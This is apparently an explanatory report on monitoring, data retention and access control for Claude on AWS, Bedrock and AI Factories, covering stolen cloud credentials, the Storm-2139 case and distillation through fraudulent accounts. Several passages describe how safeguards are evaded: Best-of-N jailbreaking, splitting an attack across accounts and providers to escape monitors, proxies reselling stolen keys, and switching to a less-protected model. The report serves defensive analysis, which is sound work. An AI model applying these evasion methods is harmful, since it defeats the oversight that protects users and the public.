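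The apps gateway replaces the cloud credentials that each developer used to hold. CloudTrail therefore probably lists the gateway's AWS identity as the caller for everyone, and an investigator would need the gateway's records to identify who made a request. The gateway has no effect on requests that bypass it. The thief with the leaked key would send requests directly to AWS, and none of the personal spending caps would apply. To enforce the controls, the bank would have to remove its employees' direct access to Claude and block long-term keys.

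Agents need a different kind of record because they can work for hours after the request that started them. CloudTrail can log that request, but the later steps take place on Anthropic's side of the gateway and probably don't appear individually in CloudTrail.

In October 2026 Anthropic began offering traces, which list the steps of a task in order. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), customers can send a record of every agent turn, model call and tool use to a monitoring tool of their choice, including the time taken, the tokens used and identifying numbers. OpenTelemetry is a format that many monitoring tools accept. The feature is in public beta, so customers can use it while Anthropic is still testing it.

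Anthropic's main guide lists the operations for setting up a trace destination as available on Claude Platform on AWS, though its announcement doesn't mention AWS customers. *Claude Platform on AWS 的 IAM 動作*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's permissions list, includes separate permissions to create a destination, test it and connect workspaces to it. This is good evidence that the feature works there, but a customer should run the test before relying on it. The guide lists no Console page for the setting, so AWS customers may have to configure it with a program.

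Traces would also help with the leaked key. For ordinary model calls and managed agents, the customer sets the traces' destination on Anthropic's platform, so the export should include the thief's calls as well as the bank's. The key's default permissions don't allow it to change the destination, and CloudTrail logs any such change by default. Anthropic doesn't list prompt text among a trace's contents, but it suggests using traces to catch poor-quality work, which would be difficult without some text. The bank should therefore check what its export contains before sending it to another company.

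### What an auditor could establish

With data events on, the bank could show an auditor which AWS identity sent a request, to which workspace, and when. If logging stayed on for a whole week, the bank could also show that no request reached the merger workspace through the gateway that week. The auditor can check that logging stayed on, because CloudTrail records changes to its own settings as management events. If data events were off, the auditor couldn't tell from an empty log whether anyone had used Claude.

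The auditor could also compare the number of ordinary model calls in the two companies' records. AWS logs requests at its gateway and Anthropic lists them separately in the Console, so a large difference would need an explanation. The auditor could not use the bill to check the token counts in this way, because Anthropic supplies the figures for both.

Outside auditors examine many AWS services against standards such as SOC and ISO, but AWS says their reports don't apply to Claude Platform on AWS. Companies often show such reports to their own auditors. AWS makes customers responsible for checking whether the platform meets their legal requirements, and an auditor who wants to know how Anthropic protects prompts, or whether it deletes them on time, has to get the evidence from Anthropic.

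CloudTrail, the Console's usage pages and the bill would not show whether an employee pasted a client's secrets into a prompt, or whether Claude gave the employee bad advice. A bank that has to answer such questions needs to save the prompts and answers itself, along with both request IDs. Anthropic recommends keeping activity logs for at least 30 days, but a bank's legal duties may require it to keep them for years. The archive of prompts and answers would be another store of confidential text to protect. It would cover only the programs the bank had set up to save their conversations, so it would not include the thief's 200,000 prompts.

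## Amazon Bedrock and the watch for misuse

Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock send their prompts to a copy of the model that AWS runs, so AWS has to detect when someone uses it to plan an attack. Anthropic writes the usage policy but can't read the conversations in which a customer might break it. Between June and September 2026, the two companies changed this arrangement twice for Anthropic's most capable models, first requiring customers to share their prompts with Anthropic and then having AWS review them instead.

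### Where Bedrock keeps Claude

In every region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one account for each lab whose models it sells. The Bedrock team owns and runs these "Model Deployment Accounts", according to AWS's *Data protection*. When Anthropic delivers a model, AWS copies the model's inference software into these accounts. The weights must be there too.

Anthropic has no access to these accounts. Its staff can't sign in to them, read Bedrock's logs or see what customers ask.

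AWS also restricts its own staff. It runs Bedrock on a principle it calls "zero operator access", under which the people who operate the machines cannot read what customers are processing. But the October 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes exceptions for misuse checks. For some models, these exceptions let AWS employees read a customer's prompts.

### Automated checks before June 2026

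Until June 2026, AWS relied on software alone to look for misuse on Bedrock. According to the early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, classifiers labeled prompts and answers with a type of harm and a confidence level. AWS used these labels to look for repeated violations, but it didn't store the text and no employee read it.

AWS could also share "classifier metrics" with the lab. It didn't define the term, but Anthropic might have been able to see from the metrics that suspected hacking was rising on Bedrock. It couldn't have used them to read a flagged prompt and check whether the classifier was right.

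AWS looks for violations of both its own rules and the lab's usage policy. When it finds a likely violation, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply or comply. This could work well with a company whose chatbot has started producing abusive text. But a deliberate attacker could make up an explanation, and before June AWS had no stored conversations to check it against.

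AWS has separate rules for images of child sexual abuse. It may block the request, keep the image for review and report it to the authorities.

### Why Anthropic began to require stored prompts

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly against helping with hacking and biological weapons. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

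Anthropic classed both as Covered Models, its term for models capable enough to need additional precautions. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required every platform offering them to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Until then, many business customers had used Claude with zero data retention, meaning that nobody stored the conversation after the model answered.

Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A classifier that judges each version separately may miss the one that succeeds, but anyone who could see all the versions together would probably recognise the attack. Spies could similarly escape notice by dividing a campaign into ordinary programming tasks.

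Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published by early September, gave more detail. It reported "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and said some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how common the problem is or how often stored prompts helped to solve it. But the basic argument for storing prompts doesn't depend on those figures, because a system that discards every conversation can't compare one with another.

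### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

When Claude Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the model accepted only one data retention setting, `provider_data_share`, which allowed AWS to send prompts and answers to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Earlier Claude models on Bedrock had no such condition.

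The new condition removed one of the main reasons to choose Bedrock, that AWS would be the only data processor. Securosis, which analyses security products, pointed to AWS's warning that data would leave its "security boundary". It argued that Bedrock had lost its neutrality and now merely passed data through to Anthropic, though it acknowledged that the requirement came from Anthropic.

The companies soon reversed the change, though the exact date is unclear. By late July, Anthropic was telling customers that retained data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. On 2 September, Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* tested the next version of Fable and found that it required a new setting, `aws_review`. Under this setting, AWS stores the prompts and answers, and only AWS employees may review them.

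AWS now says that it doesn't share customers' content with labs "today", which leaves open whether any Bedrock customer's prompts reached Anthropic during the summer. In August, AWS was advertising that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers", but that claim may have been left over from before June.

Under the October rules, AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and searches it automatically for abuse. If a classifier flags something, an AWS employee may read it. For most of the OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the flagged traffic and checks it with software.

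The October version also leaves out the earlier sentence about sharing classifier metrics with labs. AWS may still send Anthropic these metrics, but customers can no longer tell from AWS's guidance whether it does. If it doesn't, Anthropic could require AWS to watch for misuse without ever learning what AWS found.

The two companies also describe the storage period differently. AWS promises to keep Fable data for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires "at least" 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation or when legally required. These agree only if AWS deletes the data after exactly 30 days. A bank that has promised its clients a maximum period should ask AWS what happens to flagged prompts.

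### How a customer controls retention

The Bedrock setting has four levels. From the strictest to the most permissive, they are `none`, `default`, `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`, which AWS now calls "legacy". Each model has a minimum level, and Bedrock refuses a request if the customer's setting is below it. AWS's *Data retention* gives the rules for Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't a Covered Model, and for Fable 5.1:

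| Customer's setting | Request to Claude Opus 4.8 | Request to Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | AWS runs the model and stores nothing | AWS refuses |
| `default` | AWS runs the model and stores nothing | AWS refuses |
| `aws_review` | AWS runs the model and stores nothing | AWS runs the model, stores the text for up to 30 days and may review it |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | AWS runs the model and stores nothing | Same as `aws_review` |

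A bank that allows review so that it can use Fable doesn't expose its Opus prompts, because each model's own rule determines what AWS stores. Customers who chose the legacy setting in June can keep using Fable without changing anything, but AWS advises them to switch to `aws_review`. Switching would also withdraw the permission they gave AWS to share data, a permission AWS doesn't currently use.

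The bank can choose one setting for its whole AWS account in a region and a different one for a single project, such as `none` for the account and `aws_review` for a project that analyses published reports. The project's setting takes priority, so an employee with permission to change the merger team's project could switch it to `aws_review` and start using Fable. AWS would then store confidential documents that the bank had meant to exclude. The bank can prevent this with an organisation-wide service control policy.

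Bedrock's cross-region inference can send a request to another region for processing. If a customer uses it with Fable, AWS stores the prompt in the region that processed the request. A German bank that sends its requests to Frankfurt could therefore have up to 30 days of prompts stored in other regions, unless it turns the feature off or limits which regions the feature can use.

Even on Bedrock, customers who want to use Fable without any storage need Anthropic's approval, so AWS refers them to their Anthropic representative. Anthropic therefore still has considerable power over monitoring on Bedrock, although it can't read the conversations there.

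### An attack spread over several accounts

Suppose a criminal group wants to use Fable to break into hospital networks. It opens three accounts each on Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. It uses one account to write a scanning tool, another to write convincing emails to hospital staff, and the rest for other tasks in the attack. Each request looks fairly ordinary by itself.

Anthropic could compare the conversations from the three accounts on Claude Platform on AWS with one another and with those of its direct customers. It couldn't include the Bedrock accounts, whose prompts stay with AWS, or the Google accounts, whose prompts stay in Google's cloud. Each company would have a third of the evidence, so the group might escape notice even if all three searched their own records carefully.

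Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that identity checks vary by sales channel, so it might also know less about who was behind some of the accounts.

If the group put all nine accounts on Bedrock, AWS would be well placed to connect them. It holds the Fable prompts, and it might notice that the accounts shared a payment card or that one of them had also rented servers to carry out the attack. Anthropic wouldn't have that information, but it probably knows more about how people misuse Claude, since it designs the safeguards and can study attacks on its direct service. The companies could combine these strengths by telling each other which accounts they had flagged, without exchanging the conversations.

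The group could avoid later searches by using Opus 4.8 on Bedrock. AWS doesn't store prompts sent to that model, so it would have no conversations to search if investigators found the group's tools a week later. But the group would have to accept a less capable model, and software could still block a harmful request as it arrived.

Stored prompts could reveal trade secrets or legal advice if someone stole them or read them without good reason. To limit this risk on its own platforms, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open conversations, and only through a controlled process, for example after software has flagged them. It records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can also see records of access and hold their own encryption keys.

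### What regulated customers wanted instead

Many customers accepted the reasons for storing prompts but couldn't let Anthropic hold theirs. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. If a bank lets another company handle its data, it may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts. Lawyers and drug companies also work under rules about who may see particular documents, and an Anthropic reviewer wouldn't normally be allowed to see them.

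Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the prompts in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If it finds any, it alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic plans to support this on Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS and its direct service.

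This should work well against an outsider who steals an employee's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief and can compare the suspicious prompts with its other records. The same is true if an agent starts doing damage that nobody asked for.

The system would work less well if the customer itself were planning the attack, because the alert would warn the attacker. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models told Bloomberg the company would also get an alert, but not the conversation behind it. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to believe the customer's explanation or suspend a company that might be innocent. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing who may take part. Until the system is ready, it offers an exemption mainly to established businesses using Fable for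 their own internal work.

Separate storage could also make it harder to find patterns across customers, which was one of Anthropic's original reasons for keeping prompts. If three companies each store their own data, Anthropic can compare the alerts but not the conversations. An attacker who was active at all three but never triggered an alert might go unnoticed.

Anthropic began rolling out an early version to businesses in November. Meanwhile, eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable without having their conversations stored until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's usage policy and the classifiers that check requests as they arrive still apply to them, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. But nobody can review their past conversations, so for these customers Anthropic has temporarily given up the protection it considered necessary in June.

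Commercial pressure probably contributed to this. Engadget reported that Anthropic had named its retention policy as a business risk, especially if competitors offered zero retention, and that OpenAI announced such an offer in August. thezvi places Anthropic's discussion of the problem on page 49 of the share filing and mentions it among the company's third-quarter difficulties. A lab that monitors more closely than its rivals may lose the customers who are most careful about their data, who are probably also among the least likely to misuse the model.

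### Claude in the customer's own building

The arrangements announced in December 2026 move the prompts further from Anthropic. AI Factories are AWS installations that run Claude inside customers' own data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) lists the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations. A customer can also share its factory with others, such as the government agencies in a national AI programme.

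For a bank required by national law to keep certain data on its premises, this may be the only way to use a frontier model. Anthropic has no access to the content, so if a government agency used Claude in a way that Anthropic's policy forbade, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from AWS, the agency or a whistleblower.

It is less clear how much AWS would see. Amazon gives Claude Opus as an example of a model available in AI Factories, but Anthropic's list of Covered Models in late November included no version of Opus. If the factories follow Bedrock's usual rules, AWS won't store Opus prompts there either. Automated checks might still block individual requests, but neither company could later search the prompts for an attack that the checks missed.

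Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock makes a similar change to long tasks. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out each step. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs both. In the new product, AWS runs a service built around Anthropic's harness, so customers can keep the agent's work in their AWS environment.

This matters for monitoring because an agent's individual steps can look harmless. An administrator might legitimately open a file, test a password or copy a database. Someone has to look at the whole sequence to recognise a theft. Anthropic could do this for agents it runs itself, unless the customer had arranged for it to retain no data. For agents on Bedrock, the customer or AWS would have to do it.

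### Protecting the weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic also has to trust AWS with Claude's weights. Someone who stole them could run the model without any usage policy, classifier or stored record, and try to train away its refusals. The thief might be an outside hacker, a spy or an employee of the cloud provider.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential 2024 study by the US research institute RAND, identified 38 ways of attacking a lab to obtain its weights. It also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND advised labs to keep their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to limit how many people can access the weights.

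Selling through cloud providers makes this advice harder to follow. Bedrock has a deployment account for Anthropic in each region where it operates, and every AI Factory that offers Claude also needs the weights on its machines. More copies mean more places to defend and make Anthropic depend on guards, technicians and administrators it doesn't employ.

The assurance that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements for AI Factories comes from Amazon, which runs the machines. An outsider assessing the risk would want to know whether the requirements cover AWS's own employees, who tests compliance, and whether Anthropic can demand that a copy of its model be removed from a site it no longer trusts.

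Confidential computing is one way to rely less on the host's promises. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or travelling over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory as well, so that an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled text. A lab could use it to protect weights on a rented machine as follows:

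1. The lab encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
2. When the rented machine starts, its processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The lab checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
4. If they match, the lab sends the key to the protected part of the machine, which decrypts the weights there.

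The second and third steps are called attestation. They let the lab withhold the key from a machine if someone has changed its software, for instance by adding a program that copies the weights.

If Anthropic held the key to Claude's weights on Bedrock, it could stop a new machine from loading them, even though it can't sign in to AWS's deployment account. If AWS held the key, Anthropic would have to rely on its contract with AWS. AWS doesn't say in its description of the deployment accounts which company holds the key, or whether it uses this method at all.

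For AI Factories, Amazon relies on Nitro, its own system of chips and software that isolates customers' work from the people who run the machines. Amazon says the latest version gives operators no access to that work on either its Trainium chips or Nvidia's. This should make theft by a single dishonest AWS administrator much harder. But Amazon both makes and operates Trainium and Nitro, and confidential computing is most convincing when the chip's maker and operator are independent companies that would have to cooperate to cheat.

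Confidential computing can also fail for technical reasons. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected processors, and some attacks work by measuring a chip's timing or power use, or by attaching equipment to its memory. An intruder with physical access has more opportunity to try these attacks, which makes a customer's building harder to defend than a data centre that AWS controls. The approved software might also contain a mistake that leaks the weights. Attestation would not catch this, because it confirms only that the machine is running the program the lab approved.

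Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't prevent misuse by paying customers. A criminal with a valid account can still send harmful prompts, and a competitor can collect the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Confidential computing can make such misuse harder to detect if it hides the prompts from everyone except the customer. A lab can run classifiers inside the protected part of the machine and let only alerts out, but whoever receives an alert will have trouble telling a real attack from a false alarm.

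## Stolen cloud credentials and disguised customers

People can use Claude without permission even if they don't have its weights. A thief can steal the cloud credentials of a company that has access, and a company that Anthropic refuses to serve can buy access through accounts in other names. In both cases the requests come from a valid account, so the sign-in system accepts them.

### The first reported thefts

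In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack it named "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) the attackers wanted to use. The attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, stole cloud credentials from it, and used them to target ten model services hosted by cloud providers (Brucato, 2024). Brucato told The Hacker News (2024) that in this case they tried to reach Claude. Sysdig concluded that they planned to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill.

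The attackers had stolen general cloud credentials, not a key made for Claude. Such credentials give access to a model only if their permissions are broad enough.

In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, Sysdig reported rapid growth over the next four months. According to CyberInsider's summary of the report, requests rose tenfold by July 2024, most attackers went through Amazon Bedrock, and costs could exceed $100,000 a day. Most of the prompts were for role-playing conversations. Some users were in Russia and bought stolen access partly to get around large technology companies' restrictions on using their models there.

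Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, and it counted only those it could observe. The daily cost is probably the maximum a thief could run up rather than a typical loss. Still, a victim losing $100,000 a day would owe about $3 million after a month, and AWS's standard agreement generally makes the customer responsible for unauthorised use.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Court papers give a fuller account of one group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's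 findings.

Microsoft alleges that the group stole API keys from several of its customers. Some members wrote software that used the keys to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Others supplied the software to users, often for payment. The users produced thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's DALL·E, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Their requests reached Microsoft through a proxy, a server that passes messages between two other computers.

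In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited content. It learned that the keys were stolen only when it investigated. Microsoft doesn't mention any report from OpenAI or from a victim with a strange bill.

Microsoft had good records to work from. According to the complaint, Azure stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, software looked for harmful content and repeated abuse, and authorised employees could read what the software flagged. Microsoft doesn't specify which of these tools alerted it to the theft. Some customers had permission to switch off the storage, and if the thieves had stolen credentials from a customer that had done so, Microsoft would have had no stored prompts to read.

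Searching for forbidden content can also miss stolen access. Three defendants, added only in Microsoft's amended complaint and apparently living in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly used the stolen access without producing anything that broke Microsoft's rules. A thief who used a stolen key for ordinary programming would be hard to find by reading prompts, and the clearest sign might be the charges on the victim's bill.

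The case also shows the risk of relying on identity checks. Microsoft restricted the Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its eligibility criteria and gave accurate contact details. The thieves avoided those checks by using keys stolen from companies Microsoft had already approved.

Microsoft could do more than a victim could. It revoked the group's access, teiss reported, and a court order allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. It also identified some members through discovery, which lets a party to a lawsuit obtain records from others. It needed the court's help partly because the evidence was spread across several companies. The group's proxy allegedly saved images to a computer hosted by AWS, and one defendant ran a version of the software for Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

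After the seizure, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft published it as a tip and didn't confirm the number. In its complaint, Microsoft gives no total for the losses and claims only that they exceeded $5,000, the threshold in the federal computer fraud law.

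The lawsuit disrupted the group, and Microsoft planned to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. There is no public sign yet that anyone has gone to prison. The July 2026 version of Microsoft's case list, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions seized domains but no arrests or final judgment in this case, although it reports arrests or prison sentences in some others.

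More recent evidence about stolen access is thinner, since Anthropic gave no figures when it reported thefts of business customers' credentials in September 2026.

### Copying Claude through false accounts

A disguised buyer may pay its bills on time, so there may be no victim to complain. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which has accused Chinese AI companies of using disguised accounts for distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

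In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused three labs of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused seven in a longer report on 10 September, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarised. These are the main figures from the two reports:

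| Company accused | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

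Alibaba's alleged campaign used more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at almost three million exchanges in a day. That is roughly 850 per account, which a software company running coding agents might well reach. An investigator who looked at only one account could therefore mistake it for a busy customer.

The prompts could look ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might also write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

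To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, request times and other request metadata. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details from Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that, in Alibaba's case, Anthropic connected the accounts through a shared fixed prompt designed to extract Claude's reasoning.

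Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch is evidence of intent, since a lab collecting training data has reason to want the newest model's answers.

Some of the people whose prompts reached Claude may not have known it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar, and some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state-linked users. Those users had never agreed to share their data with Anthropic, and the account records would not have identified them.

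### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic hasn't published the account records, so outsiders can't check how it identified each lab. It also has a political interest in the matter, because it argued in its February announcement that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026, telling a US congressional committee that Chinese companies had extracted data from ChatGPT, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a similar warning, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American labs, so their warning isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

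The three labs accused in February hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported for China's state-run Global Times that Alibaba had not replied to their request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic named SenseTime itself in September.

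Tian is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't rebut the accusation that the companies used false accounts to get around a ban. His objection is stronger against claims about how much the copying mattered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. A lab could collect millions of answers and gain little from most of them.

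### Enforcing a ban on Chinese customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It has cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). The ban on subsidiaries is hard to enforce because an internet address or payment card may reveal a customer's location but not who owns the company.

Moonshot allegedly forwarded its users' requests through 5,380 accounts, mostly in Singapore and Japan. A check that blocked only Chinese addresses would have let these accounts in. Enforcing an ownership rule requires finding out which company is behind an account and who controls that company. A buyer can still give a false name or pay another company to buy access on its behalf.

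Anthropic says labs get around the ban through commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

These services are harder to stop because they spread their traffic over both Anthropic's own platform and third-party clouds. Anthropic doesn't reveal how many of the 24,000 accounts were on each. It would normally need a cloud provider's help to find accounts using models that the provider runs. Anthropic says that "industry partners" who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms confirmed some of its findings, and that it now shares technical warning signs with cloud providers and other labs.

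The weakness extended beyond the cloud providers. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened the checks on all three. Stricter checks will also slow down some genuine students and small companies.

### Whether cloud sign-in makes models safer

Companies can make some thefts harder by replacing long-lived keys with role-based access. Microsoft, whose case against Storm-2139 centres on stolen API keys, advises customers to do this for important systems. But keys are the default for most Azure services, so many customers may never switch.

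Roles wouldn't necessarily have stopped the intruders in Sysdig's first case, who broke into a system and took cloud credentials from it. If a program on a server has a role, someone who controls the server can often use that role too. The role's credentials expire, but the intruder can get new ones until the owner notices the break-in. According to teiss, the Storm-2139 group also used stolen credentials for Entra ID, the identity system that Microsoft recommends instead of keys.

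The benefit of cloud sign-in therefore depends on who notices the misuse and what they can do about it:

| | A thief uses a customer's credentials | A banned buyer uses false names |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Can spot unexplained use or costs and cancel the credential | Is part of the scheme |
| Cloud provider | Can spot unusual activity and suspend the account | Can connect accounts that share payment or registration details, and close them |
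| Lab that runs the model itself | Can spot prompts that don't fit the customer and suspend the customer's organisation | Can connect accounts with similar prompts and ban them |
| Lab whose model the cloud provider runs | Usually has no prompts to examine and depends on the provider | Usually has no prompts to examine and depends on the provider |

Cloud sign-in helps most when an account holder discovers that its credentials have been stolen. A bank, for example, can remove the affected role and leave its other programs running. Anthropic could suspend the bank's whole Claude organisation, but that would also block the bank's legitimate use. The bank is also the best judge of whether a request came from its own staff. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic receives a valid identity token whether the bank or a thief is using the role.

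The same system does very little to stop a buyer who opened the account to deceive. The buyer can assign roles carefully, rotate its credentials and keep perfect logs, because it wants to keep using Claude. AWS can confirm that each request came from the account without knowing which company will receive the answer. Anthropic and AWS also earn money from these accounts as long as the bills are paid, so both have a financial reason not to investigate them too closely. However, Anthropic also has a strong competitive reason to stop rivals from copying its model.

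Stolen credentials may also help disguised buyers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a news article, adds that the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. If so, some of the accounts or keys used for the copying belonged to real customers, and closing them would have cut off innocent companies.

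Safeguards built around the model can work even when nobody knows who the customer is. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but found its defences harder to get past and switched to the older Opus 4.6. Fable's extra protection seems to have worked, but Zhipu could still use a false account to copy a less protected model.

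## The AWS outage of October 2025

A sign-in system can also lock out authorized customers. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services for more than 14 hours, including some of the sign-in functions that Claude Platform on AWS now depends on. The product didn't exist yet, but the outage shows how it could fail.

### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their work. To connect, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numeric address of a machine that can respond.

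AWS updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner draws up lists of addresses, known as plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), AWS explains how two Enactors erased the addresses between them:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays.
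2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor was deleting old plans, and it deleted the one that the first had just applied.

DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia stopped pointing to any servers at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. The deletion also prevented the Enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 am.

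### How the fault spread

AWS rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. The system that manages the physical machines behind EC2 has to check in with each one every few minutes, and those checks rely on a database called DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system gradually lost contact with the machines. Servers that customers had already started kept running, but AWS couldn't reliably start new ones.

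When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to reconnect to so many machines at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 am AWS could start some new servers again. But many of them had no working connection because a backlog delayed their network settings.

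This disrupted AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers and stop using any server that fails a health check. New servers failed the checks until their network settings arrived, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring them. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which then took healthy equipment out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

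The load balancer problem caused a second round of errors in the Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials and identity tokens. These are the main stages, in Pacific time:

| What failed or slowed down | When | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| Signing in to the AWS website | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am | 1 hour 34 minutes |
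| Obtaining credentials and tokens from STS | 11:51 pm to 1:19 am | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| The same, for the second time | 8:31 am to 9:59 am | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Starting new servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| Connecting through load balancers | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | 8 hours 39 minutes |

### Which AI services failed

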